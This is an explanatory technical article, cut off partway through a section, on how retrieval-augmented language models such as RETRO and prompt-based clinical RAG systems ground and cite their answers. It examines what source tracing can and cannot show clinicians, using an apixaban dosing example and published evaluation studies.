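# Grounding and source tracing in retrieval-augmented language models, and what they add to clinical trust

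## Why would sources make a clinician trust a language model?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from an external collection, such as a set of clinical guidelines or drug labels, before it answers. Most medical RAG tools place the passages in the prompt, the text the model processes before writing, and print citations beside the finished sentences. RETRO, a model DeepMind published in 2021, instead takes in retrieved passages through layers inside the network.

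Large numbers of clinicians have adopted AI tools that draw on the medical literature. OpenEvidence, a platform that summarises peer-reviewed medical research, reported in July 2025 that 65,000 newly verified US clinicians were joining every month (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*). The usual argument for trusting a retrieval system is that clinicians can trace its statements to evidence. This argument starts from what goes wrong when a model works without sources.

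### How a language model comes to state a fact

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, by running the model over a very large body of text and adjusting the weights to give the token that came next a higher probability. After "the usual dose of apixaban is 5 mg", a well-trained model gives "twice" a high probability because medical writing so often continues that way. The program has no entry for apixaban that an editor could correct. Whatever a model can state from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge.

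This procedure yields plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, even when the training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved it by using a language model as a test of validity. They took a pool made up half of valid statements and half of random plausible errors, and counted a statement as valid if the model gave it a probability above a fixed threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor:

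error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the first correction is tiny, and δ is usually small after the first stage of training. The error rate therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to tell true statements from false ones. This is easy for spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Like a birthday, a dosing threshold for a rarely discussed drug is hard to infer from patterns.

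Later training could teach a model to output "I don't know", but most tests used to rank models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models for such tests are teaching them to guess, and their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve.

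Parametric knowledge also goes out of date, because a model's weights stay fixed after training while guidelines change. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, which reviews medical trials, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 the reviewers had concluded that the antibiotics may help. Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions. That range is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random choice among the three possible verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time.

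Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from revised guidelines, with options that included the current recommendation, the superseded one and two plausible but invented ones. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the superseded one 15% and the two invented ones together 3%, so its wrong choices were usually old guidance. Across models, accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date the training text ended. This is probably because older guidance has had more time to accumulate mentions. Vladika and colleagues found that early Cochrane reviews appear more often than recent ones in Dolma, an open collection of training text.

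### What retrieval adds

A RAG system searches a collection of documents before the model writes an answer. Software divides the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the software scores each passage by how closely it matches the question, using shared words, a numerical representation of meaning, or both, and copies the best few into the prompt. The model still predicts tokens in the same way, but each prediction now also depends on the retrieved text, such as the wording of a guideline.

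Retrieval adds passages to the prompt without changing the model's weights, so an editor can replace last year's guideline in the collection without retraining the model, and the software can log which passages it supplied. But every prediction still depends on both the prompt and the weights, and nothing guarantees that the output will follow the passage when the two disagree.

### One prescription and the terms it needs

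Take an invented patient, 82 years old and weighing 58 kg, with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. A clinician asks a RAG system for the dose of apixaban, a drug against clotting sold as Eliquis. The answer is on the US label, the prescribing text that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. Under the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, revised in April 2025, most patients with this condition take 5 mg twice daily. The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily for anyone with at least two of these characteristics:

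- age of 80 or more
- body weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, of 1.5 mg/dL or more

This patient has the first two, so the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily whatever the creatinine.

Suppose the system gives that dose, explains the rule, and links to section 2.1 of the label. The link is an attribution because it connects a statement to a source. Traceability means that a reader can follow the statement back to the text cited as its support, which depends on the system having kept the document, the version and the passage. A link to a label of several dozen pages, with no section given, is an attribution with poor traceability.

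A source supports a statement if someone reading only the source could confirm every part of the statement. Section 2.1 supports the dosing rule, but the patient's age and weight come from the chart, so the clinician has to confirm them there. If the system added that the lower dose prevents strokes as well as the higher one, section 2.1 would not support that claim, though the link would look the same.

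Grounding means making an answer depend on supplied evidence and not only on parametric knowledge. A particular citation is faithful if the model used the cited text to produce the statement. The apixaban rule is common in medical writing, so a model could well produce it from its weights and attach section 2.1 afterwards. The clinician would see the same answer and link either way, and the label would support the answer equally well. Changing the label would reveal the difference. If the system were given a version with an age limit of 85, this patient, whose creatinine is normal, would meet only one criterion. A grounded system would then answer 5 mg, while one relying on its weights would still answer 2.5 mg.

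Factual correctness is whether a statement is true, which a supporting source does not guarantee. For example, section 5.2 of the apixaban label lists andexanet alfa (Andexxa) as an available agent for reversing the drug's effect in adults. The FDA's *Update on the Safety of Andexxa by AstraZeneca* (2025) announced that the manufacturer would end US sales on 22 December 2025; the agency had concluded that the product's risks, including clots, outweighed its benefits. According to *In Brief* (2026), a notice in the drug bulletin The Medical Letter, no other drug had FDA approval for urgent reversal of apixaban. If a system cites the April 2025 label for the statement that Andexxa is on the US market, the label supports the statement and the system may have used it faithfully, but the statement is out of date.

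Another consideration is applicability, or whether a true statement fits the patient and the decision. If the same 82-year-old had a clot in a leg vein instead of atrial fibrillation, the FDA label would set the dose at 10 mg twice daily for seven days and 5 mg twice daily after that. The two-of-three rule applies only to atrial fibrillation, and the label calls for no reduction when treating a clot, even in patients with impaired kidneys. An answer of 2.5 mg, backed by an accurate quotation of the atrial fibrillation rule, would start this patient on a quarter of the labelled dose. Retrieval software could easily return the wrong lines, because "2.5 mg twice daily" also appears on the label for preventing clots after hip or knee replacement and for preventing a recurrence after at least six months of treatment. The patient's other drugs matter too. For a patient already taking 2.5 mg, the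 label's instruction is to avoid combining apixaban with itraconazole, an antifungal, or with other drugs that affect apixaban in the same way.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care. It separates factual correctness from grounding, and it does not count the mere presence of a citation as evidence that the citation is correct. But its category of "grounding and faithfulness" covers whether the retrieved text supports the answer and whether the answer stays within that text. In the terms used here, that is mostly support, because an answer can pass such a check even if the model took it from its weights.

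### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a clinician's expectation that the system's answers will be good. Reliance is an act, such as prescribing 2.5 mg because the system gave that figure. Trustworthiness is a property of the system that depends on how often, and under what conditions, its answers are right. A tired resident may rely on a tool without trusting it much, and a clinician can trust an untrustworthy tool for years if nothing visibly goes wrong. A questionnaire on which clinicians rate a cited answer as more trustworthy measures their attitude. It gives little evidence about how they act, and even less about whether the system is trustworthy.

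Calibrated trust means relying on a system's answers when they are right and not when they are wrong. Accepting the same share of answers as the system gets right is not enough. If a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a clinician who knows this accepts 90 of its answers at random, the clinician will on average accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and reject 9 right ones. To do better, the clinician needs a way to tell wrong answers from right ones when deciding whether to accept them, which citations may provide.

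### The medical case for retrieval

Proponents first argue that external sources can keep a model's answers current. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, point out that updating an external source is easier, faster and cheaper than retraining a model. They add that these sources can supply information that public training text is unlikely to contain, such as a patient's earlier pathology reports or a hospital's own policy on which follow-up tests to run.

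Retrieval also appeals because it gives a hospital control over the sources. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Understanding Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote for Mayo Clinic Platform that consumer chatbots take their content from the internet, errors included, whereas a hospital can restrict retrieval to collections its staff already trust, such as the Cochrane Library or the National Library of Medicine. On this view, a clinician's trust in the system rests partly on confidence in the library it draws from. They also cautioned that retrieval does not solve every problem.

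The reason most directly tied to traceability is that sources provide an audit trail. Halamka and Cerrato describe an exchange in which ChatGPT-4 accurately described the diabetes drug metformin, then, when asked how it had learned so much, replied that it held a master's degree in public health. Without retrieval, a model asked where its information came from can hallucinate the answer. A RAG system can show the documents and passages it retrieved. Ngo and colleagues argue that this allows the output to be reviewed, validated and audited in a field where accountability is required.

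Citing sources fits how clinicians already justify their decisions. Lozano and colleagues call source traceability critical to evidence-based medicine, the practice of using the best current evidence to decide the care of individual patients. When ten headache specialists in their study tried to tell an expert-written summary from three machine-written ones, reference quality was among the features they named most often. Lozano and colleagues also report that in earlier studies, retrieval reduced hallucinations and raised clinicians' trust compared with models without retrieval. The increase in trust does not show whether clinicians' trust matches the models' reliability.

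### The argument in five premises

Between "it cites a source" and "a clinician can trust it" lie several steps that the proponents' case tends to run together. Written out, they are these:

1. The system finds relevant, sound text.
2. The answer comes from that text.
3. The citations support the statements.
4. Supported statements are true and fit the patient.
5. Clinicians can and do check.

The first four describe the system and its sources, and small failures in them add up. If each held for 95% of answers, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 81%. Researchers have also tested some of them more than others. Of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 47 tested retrieval quality separately from the final answer, and only 12 tested whether the citations were correct.

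Where the model got its answer (premise 2) matters a good deal when nobody checks the answer. It hardly matters when the clinician reads the label and the label supports the dose. It also matters for keeping answers up to date, since a new guideline in the collection helps only if the answers follow it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the updated guidance. The best model recognised 98% of the revisions but carried only 78% over in full.

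Premise 5 claims that clinicians can check the sources and that they do. They can check only if the source is open to them, the passage is easy to find and they have the time and knowledge to judge it. Whether they do check depends on how they behave on a working day, and only 17 of the 157 studies went beyond offline testing to a workflow trial, a prospective study or actual deployment. A clinician who reads every cited passage can catch many of the system's failures, but saves less time and has less need to trust the system at all, while one who reads none depends entirely on premises 1 to 4.

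## How does RETRO use retrieved text, and what can be traced afterwards?

Premise 2 in the argument for trusting cited answers was that the answer comes from the retrieved text. RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) is a good case for examining this premise because its published equations determine which passages can influence which words. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) set out to separate two things a language model gains as it grows: more computation per word and more room to memorise its training text. They moved part of the memorising into a searchable database. Their largest model had 7.5 billion weights and drew on about 1.75 trillion tokens of stored text. On a broad collection of test documents, it predicted words about as well as models with about 25 times as many weights.

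### The database and the search

The software splits documents into chunks of 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words. For each chunk, the database stores a key for searching and a value that the model receives. To make the key, BERT, an older Google language model, turns each token in the chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the software averages these vectors. Passages with similar content tend to have similar keys. The value is the chunk itself, written N, and its continuation F, the next 64 tokens in the original document.

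Once a chunk C of the running text is complete, the software computes its average BERT vector and looks for the stored chunks at the smallest squared distance from it:

d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

The double bars stand for L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to vectors with hundreds of entries. RETRO received the two nearest neighbours during training and as many as 100 in some tests. The full database has 28 billion keys, too many to compare one by one, so RETRO used an approximate search that takes about 10 milliseconds and can miss the closest match.

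BERT's weights stay frozen while RETRO trains, so the researchers could compute every key once and look up all the training neighbours in advance. It also means that the search finds text resembling the text so far, without having been trained to find answers. A chunk about an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation would bring back other passages about elderly patients with the condition, whether or not those passages included a dose of apixaban.

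The continuation improved RETRO's predictions more than the matching chunk did. Borgeaud and colleagues trained small versions of RETRO with different parts of the retrieved text and measured bits per byte, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. On ordinary web pages the score was 0.987 without retrieval, 0.950 with only the matching chunks, 0.895 with only the continuations, and 0.822 with both. The continuations alone gave 56% of the full gain and the matching chunks alone 22%. This makes sense for a program that predicts what comes next, but it complicates tracing. If the matching chunk describes the patients and the continuation gives their dose, the search has compared only the description, so a small distance in the records is not evidence that the dose fits.

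### How the passages enter the network

Like most language models, RETRO is a transformer. It holds a vector for each position in the text. A stack of layers updates this vector in turn, and the final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. In self-attention layers, a position's vector takes in information from earlier positions in the same text. RETRO adds chunked cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the retrieved passages. In the smallest model, these are layers 6, 9 and 12 of 12.

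The passages first go through an encoder, a separate two-layer network that produces one vector for each retrieved token. The encoder also receives the chunk that triggered the search, so the same sentence from a drug label would get different vectors in an answer about atrial fibrillation and in one about leg clots. In its simplest form, cross-attention then computes

CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

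Here h is the vector at one position in the text, Y is a table with one row for each encoded token in the retrieved passages, and K, Q and V are matrices of trained weights. The product Y K Qᵀ h scores each retrieved token's relevance to that position. Softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Multiplying the shares by Y V gives a weighted average of the retrieved tokens' content, which the network adds to h.

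The attention is "chunked" because each position has direct access to the neighbours of only one chunk. If Eᵤ stands for the encoded neighbours of chunk u, the rule is

output at position 64u + i − 1 = CA(h, Eᵤ), for i from 1 to 64

A sequence of 2,048 tokens has 32 chunks of 64 tokens each. Chunk 2 covers positions 65 to 128, and chunk 3 covers 129 to 192. With u = 2, the rule covers positions 128 to 191, so position 130 is the case i = 3. It attends to the neighbours of chunk 2, although it lies in chunk 3. Chunk 2 has two neighbours of 128 tokens each (64 for the match and 64 for its continuation), so Y has 256 rows. The resulting vector helps to predict token 131.

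When the model is writing token 131, it cannot use chunk 3's own neighbours, because the search needs the whole chunk and most of chunk 3 does not exist yet. It cannot attend directly to chunk 1's neighbours either, but they can still affect the token. Positions 64 to 127 attended to them, and self-attention in later layers carries information from those positions to position 130. When RETRO is generating text, chunk 1's neighbours also influence the wording of chunk 2, and that wording determines the next search. By position 2,000, a token depends directly on two passages and potentially on 60 others.

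The first 63 positions receive no retrieved text, so RETRO would answer a 20-token question about a dose from its weights alone. In their question-answering test, Borgeaud and colleagues added padding to the left of each question so that the word "answer:" fell at the end of the first chunk. The retrieved passages also change only every 64 tokens. If an answer moved from the dose to drug interactions early in a chunk, the model would keep receiving passages retrieved for the text about the dose. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of RETRO rebuilt at NVIDIA that lets the user set a shorter interval, which requires more computation.

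### What a log can show

RETRO generates text without citations, but for each search a developer can log the chunk that triggered it, the passages returned, their distances and the version of the database. Combined with the chunk rule, this log identifies the passages that fed directly into a sentence and the earlier ones that could have affected it indirectly. It also rules out passages retrieved too late to matter, since text first returned for chunk 5 cannot have influenced a statement in chunk 3.

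A reader cannot tell from the log which of the supplied passages produced a statement, or whether any of them did. In each of several layers, cross-attention blends 256 rows into one average and adds it to a vector that already contains what the network has computed from its weights. A developer could also record the attention shares. A large share for the token "2.5" would mean that one layer drew heavily on that token, but later layers may have cancelled its effect, and the model might have written "2.5" without it.

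An earlier design that Borgeaud and colleagues used for comparison, kNN-LM, is easier to take apart. It computes one set of next-token probabilities from stored text and another from an ordinary language model, and mixes them:

p = λ p(stored text) + (1 − λ) p(model)

For any word, one can calculate how much of its probability came from the stored text. But Borgeaud and colleagues point out that the network never processes the retrieved text, which limits what the model can do with it beyond repeating it. RETRO passes the text through many layers, so the contributions of the text and the network can no longer be separated by simple arithmetic.

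Borgeaud and colleagues tried to show the influence of retrieved passages by colouring each generated word according to how long a string it shared with them. Shared wording suggests influence, but the database came from the same collection as the training text, so the model could have learned the same phrase during training. They also compared the probability of each word with retrieval on and off, which is better evidence. One test document was a Wikipedia article about the novel *Great Circle*, written after they had built the database. The retrieved passages made the name *Publishers Weekly* much more probable at the point where the article quotes a review in that magazine.

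Those passages were about other books that *Publishers Weekly* had also reviewed. A citation to them would have correctly identified what influenced the prediction, but the passages did not support the statement. The comparison also switched off all the passages at once, and since both contained the magazine's name, it could not show which one had made the difference. Changing a single passage and rerunning the model would be a more direct test.

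### Four samples as evidence

Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that retrieval makes language models "more factual and interpretable". As evidence, they cited four samples of generated text, shown next to the retrieved passages. Three of them continue the opening of *Hamlet*, the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and the digits of pi. The database held copies of all three, and RETRO mostly reproduced them, which shows that it can copy text it is given. With retrieval off, it invented lines, articles and digits.

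The remaining sample, about beavers, is closer to how a clinical tool would have to work, because RETRO did not have to repeat any one text. The researchers chose a prompt ending with the words "They build". RETRO continued with "their houses called beaver dams", although both retrieved passages call the homes lodges. One passage also explains that beavers build them in the ponds they have created. A little later, RETRO described the beavers gnawing at rocks. The passages retrieved at that point describe beavers picking up rocks and gnawing at trees, so the model seems to have combined the verb from one sentence with the object from another.

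With retrieval off, the model began with a correct statement about dams creating ponds, then drifted to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. Retrieval kept the text on its subject in this sample, but the first claim in that text was still false. A reader with the retrieved passages could have caught the error, which is a real benefit, but only by checking them. Four samples without a count of errors cannot show that a model is more factual.

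### Updating and deleting passages

Borgeaud and colleagues also thought that updating the database might replace costly retraining. They proposed deleting private or offensive passages from the database after training. Deletion stops the search from returning a passage, but it does not remove what the weights have learned from the same text. With retrieval switched off, RETRO still predicted text about as well as an ordinary model of its size, so its weights hold a great deal of information. The researchers suggested differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can retain about any one record, but they did not try it.

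The database can also contain both old and new versions of the same information. Another example in the paper uses a Wikipedia article on the Tokyo Paralympics. One retrieved passage still had the games scheduled for August and September 2020, while in the other the organisers had moved them to 2021. The old dates happened to be useful here, because the article went on to mention the original schedule. But RETRO's design has no way to mark a passage as superseded. To change the age limit in the apixaban rule, an editor would have to replace the label and also find every article and guideline in the database that repeats the old limit. That is feasible in a hospital's own collection, but hardly in a trillion tokens of web pages and books.

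There is some evidence that changing RETRO's database changes its output without retraining. Wang and colleagues compared RETRO with a GPT model of similar size that had no retrieval. On a standard set of prompts, GPT generated toxic language 37% of the time. RETRO did so 39% to 40% of the time when it retrieved from its training text and 35% of the time when it retrieved from Wikipedia. The differences are small, but RETRO's rate was higher than GPT's with one database and lower with the other, which supports Halamka and Cerrato's view that the choice of sources matters.

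### How much of the gain is copying?

RETRO's main results in 2021 measured how well it predicted text. On web pages, a RETRO model with 172 million weights scored 0.82 bits per byte, slightly better than the 0.84 of an ordinary model with 1.5 billion weights. The largest RETRO model scored 0.66, compared with 0.78 for its ordinary counterpart. These scores are hard to interpret when the test text, or something close to it, is also in the database, because a retrieval model can look up the passage it is meant to predict. The researchers had removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, but fragments and near-copies remained.

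To measure this leakage, they took each 64-token chunk of the test text, retrieved its ten closest neighbours from the training data and found the longest string of tokens it shared with any of them. They then recalculated the scores using only chunks below a given overlap. RETRO benefited more from overlap than ordinary models did, but it stayed ahead even on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest match. They concluded that copying explained only a modest part of the gain. On 23 Wikipedia articles that were new or heavily edited after they had collected the training data, and so had almost no overlap, the largest model improved by about 6%, from 0.65 to 0.61, compared with 15% on the web pages.

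Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, suspected that a limit of eight tokens was too high. They built their own RETRO model and sorted individual tokens by overlap. For example, if a retrieved passage contains "2.5 mg twice daily" and the text so far ends in "2.5 mg twice", the next word, "daily", has an overlap of four, counting each word as a token. This is because "daily" and the three words before it appear in the passage in the same order. A token that appears nowhere in the passages has an overlap of zero.

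Norlund and colleagues measured loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct token a lower probability. Retrieval cut the loss by 11% overall, 42% on computer code and only 3% on Wikipedia. Almost all of the reduction came from overlapping tokens. At an overlap of five, the average loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap, as if the model had entered a "copy mode". Retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance for tokens with no overlap. A chunk that passed the eight-token limit could therefore still have a lower loss because of a copied name or date.

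Their model had 425 million weights and a database about 2.5% the size of DeepMind's, so the result may not carry over fully to the largest RETRO. They lacked the computing power to train a separate model without retrieval, so they compared RETRO with itself after removing the cross-attention layers. But DeepMind's own figures on database size fit their account. For the largest model, a database of 9 billion tokens brought only about a tenth of the full gain on web pages, and the step from 900 billion tokens to the complete database brought around 40% of it. If the benefit came mainly from general knowledge, it should level off much sooner, whereas the chance of finding a near-copy of a given web page keeps rising as pages are added.

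The gain does level off early when the task is answering questions. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion weights, placed five retrieved passages in the prompt, and measured how well the models predicted the correct answers on nine sets of questions. With a database of one token per model weight, the models typically reached 91% of the largest gain observed. This is encouraging for hospitals with small, well-chosen libraries. Passages a model had already seen in training gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of new ones. Retrieval can therefore help a model use what it has already learned, which makes it even harder to tell whether a correct statement came from the passage or from the weights.

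A clinician would rather have a model copy a dose from the label than reconstruct it from memory. But when the label lists several doses, the model has to combine the text with the patient's details to pick the right one. The evidence that RETRO combines retrieved passages with other information in this way is much weaker than the evidence that it copies from them.

### Question answering and the return to the prompt

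Borgeaud and colleagues also tested RETRO on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers from Wikipedia. Answers had to match a reference answer exactly. After further training on the task, RETRO got 45.5% right, compared with 30.4% for a closed-book model of similar size, which had to answer from its weights. Fusion-in-Decoder, another design of the time, reached 51.4%. The 20 passages RETRO received for each question came from DPR, a retriever trained for question answering, instead of RETRO's own BERT search, so the test measured how well RETRO used good passages.

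RETRO's developers suspected that the model relied too little on the retrieved text, and they recommended that future work force it to rely on that text more. Fusion-in-Decoder builds on a type of network whose original training makes it rely more on its encoder. This is the paper's most telling remark for premise 2, because a model can receive the right passage through its cross-attention layers and still generate its text mostly from what is stored in its weights.

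Wang and colleagues found similar results when they replicated RETRO. Their plain version, trained on less text than DeepMind's, answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, only about five points more than GPT without retrieved passages. When they put the passages into GPT's prompt instead, GPT scored 50.9%. They then built a hybrid, RETRO++, which receives the most relevant passage in the prompt and the others through the encoder.

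| Study | Model | Where the passages go | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgeaud and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | No passages | 30.4% |
| Borgeaud and colleagues | RETRO | Encoder | 45.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT | No passages | 36.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | RETRO | Encoder | 40.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT | Prompt | 50.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | RETRO++ | Best passage in the prompt, the rest in the encoder | 54.1% |

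Moving the best passage into the prompt raised RETRO's score by 13 points. RETRO++ also scored about three points higher than GPT given passages in its prompt, so training with retrieval helped too. It may have made the model less sensitive to poor passages. When Wang and colleagues put retrieved text in front of GPT without any further training, its accuracy on a set of standard tests fell sharply to around 24.5%.

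They also tested factual accuracy directly, using models with about 1.5 billion weights. When the models always chose the most probable next token, 39.9% of the names and similar details in GPT's text had no basis in reference documents, compared with 37.4% in RETRO's. The reference documents supported 12.9% of GPT's sentences and 16.7% of RETRO's. These differences almost disappeared when the models chose more randomly among probable tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, RETRO scored one or two percentage points higher than GPT. These results support the claim of greater factual accuracy better than four samples do, but the effect is modest, and most of RETRO's sentences in these tests still lacked support from the reference documents.

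### What became of the design

DeepMind released neither RETRO's code nor its trained weights, so later work depended on reconstructions. The NVIDIA team built the largest, *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023). They added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention layers to a GPT model with 43 billion weights, continued its training with retrieval, and then trained it to follow instructions. They compared it with a GPT model that had gone through the same steps without RETRO's layers and received its passages in the prompt. InstructRetro was on average 7% better on short questions and reading tasks, and 16% better on summaries. To their surprise, the team could then remove the encoder and lose almost nothing. This left an ordinary language model that training with RETRO had made better at using passages in its prompt.

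Some researchers have kept parts of RETRO's design. *Retro-li* (2024) fitted a small RETRO onto GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) describes a model that takes in pre-encoded chunks through cross-attention, as RETRO does, but chooses them using its own internal vectors instead of a separate search model like BERT. *UNREAL* (2026) builds on that approach and also uses one network for both searching and writing. Such systems could still log the chosen chunks for tracing. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) instead trains a separate module to hold the long-term memory in its weights, so the finished model needs no database and has no retrieved passages to log.

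Nobody appears to have published a clinical test of RETRO itself. Borgeaud and colleagues measured how well it predicts medical articles. RETRO scored 0.542 bits per byte on PubMed abstracts, compared with 0.639 for an ordinary model, and 0.419 on full papers, compared with 0.588 (lower is better). Predicting the words of a paper is very different from answering a clinician's question, and overlapping text may account for part of the gain.

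The medical model most similar to RETRO is BioReader (Frisoni, Mizutani and colleagues, 2022, *BIOREADER*), which adds RETRO's cross-attention to SciFive, a biomedical language model. Its database held about 200,000 abstracts of randomised trials, cut into chunks of only 16 tokens. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, BioReader gave the expected answer 43.0% of the time, compared with 34.6% for SciFive without retrieval. BioLinkBERT, a larger model without retrieval, did slightly better than BioReader, at 44.6%.

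Frisoni and colleagues also added the abstracts of ten COVID-19 papers to BioReader's database, without retraining the model, and asked two questions they had written to match. One described a man with fever, cough and severe breathing problems in January 2020, and BioReader's diagnosis changed from bronchiolitis to COVID-19. The other asked how to prevent infection, and the answer changed from disinfecting the respiratory tract to vaccination. This is the most direct evidence from the RETRO family that new medical text can change an answer, but two questions written around the added abstracts cannot show how often it would.

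Because a correct answer may differ in wording from the reference, three annotators with biomedical training judged 120 answers by hand. For the 30 exam questions in this set, they rated 48.6% of BioReader's answers as correct and 38.0% of SciFive's, a difference of about three questions. They judged the answers' correctness and fluency, but not whether the retrieved abstracts supported them.

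## How do clinical question-answering systems attach citations?

Most clinical systems, unlike RETRO, put the retrieved passages in the prompt. Each passage can have a label, such as [3], that the model can repeat after a sentence. The steps before the passages enter the prompt determine what the system can cite.

### From a collection to an answer

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, write the usual process as one formula:

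y = G(q, S(q, R(q, K)))

R searches the collection K for passages relevant to the question q. S reranks them, though some systems skip this step. The language model G then generates the answer y from the question and the best passages.

Developers first choose the documents that the system can retrieve. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which 90 used research literature such as PubMed abstracts, 68 used clinical guidelines and 34 used electronic health records. Of the 229 studies that reported where their data came from, 184 used only public data, so their systems could not have cited a hospital's own policies.

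Software then splits the documents into chunks, and the chunk size affects how easily a clinician can trace a citation. A short chunk may include the apixaban label's "2.5 mg twice daily" without the heading that gives the condition it applies to. A long chunk keeps the heading but gives the clinician more to read. To make citations traceable, the software also has to store the document title, version and section with each chunk.

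For keyword search, most developers use BM25, which scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense search, which RETRO uses, compares vectors and can match "cancer" with "neoplasm". Yang and colleagues found that, of the 224 studies that named a method, 189 used only dense search, 11 used only keyword search and 24 used both. They also caution that most of the models that produce the vectors were trained mainly on English text.

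A reranker is a slower model that processes the question and a candidate passage together. For the 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, it might move the passage with the two-of-three rule above those on treating clots. The software then copies the top few passages into the prompt, usually with labels and an instruction to answer from them.

Such a system works with almost any language model, without extra layers, and typically searches once, using the question, whereas RETRO searches again after every 64 tokens. Its log is simpler, with one query and one list of passages. But every word of the answer can draw on every passage in the prompt, so this log, unlike RETRO's, can't be used to rule out any passage as an influence.

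### The original RAG formula

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their model kept the passages apart. A retriever gave each of the top few Wikipedia passages z a probability p(z|x) for the question x. A generator, the language model BART, then read the question with one passage at a time. In the version called RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer y is

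p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The product is the probability of the whole answer, token by token, given one passage. The sum adds up these probabilities over the passages, weighted by how relevant the retriever considers each one. RAG-Token reverses the order and sums over the passages at every token, so different passages can contribute to different words:

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

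Suppose the passage with the atrial fibrillation rule has a weight of 0.6 and gives the token "2.5" a probability of 0.9, while a passage on treating clots has a weight of 0.4 and gives it a probability of 0.1. The token's total probability is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.58, and the first passage contributes 0.54 of that, or 93%. The formula gives each passage's share for every token in the same way.

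These shares may not show where the words came from. When the model wrote about Hemingway's novels, one passage dominated at the word "Sun", but the shares evened out for the rest of the title *The Sun Also Rises*. BART could complete the title without any passage, so the rest of it probably came from BART's weights. On Natural Questions, the model gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it.

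Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the part of the retriever that encodes questions together, using only questions and correct answers. Developers of current systems usually combine a ready-made search model with a ready-made language model and put all the passages, z₁ to zₖ, into one prompt:

p(y|x) = Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z₁, …, zₖ, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The model can now compare passages, for example a dosing rule with a warning about itraconazole. But it no longer sums over passages, so the system can't calculate each passage's share and needs another way to link statements to sources.

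### Three ways to attach a source

Some systems have the model add citations as it writes the answer. The prompt contains numbered passages and an instruction to put the relevant number after each statement. The prompt and the cited answer are kept as the record, so software can confirm that passage [3] exists and display it. But the model predicts "[3]" in the same way as any other token, so it may put that number after a sentence it took from passage [1] or from its training.

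Models do worse at citing without retrieved passages. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked three models to supply references from memory. The two smaller ones produced wrong, invented or badly formatted references. GPT-4o's were well formatted, but all dated from before 2018.

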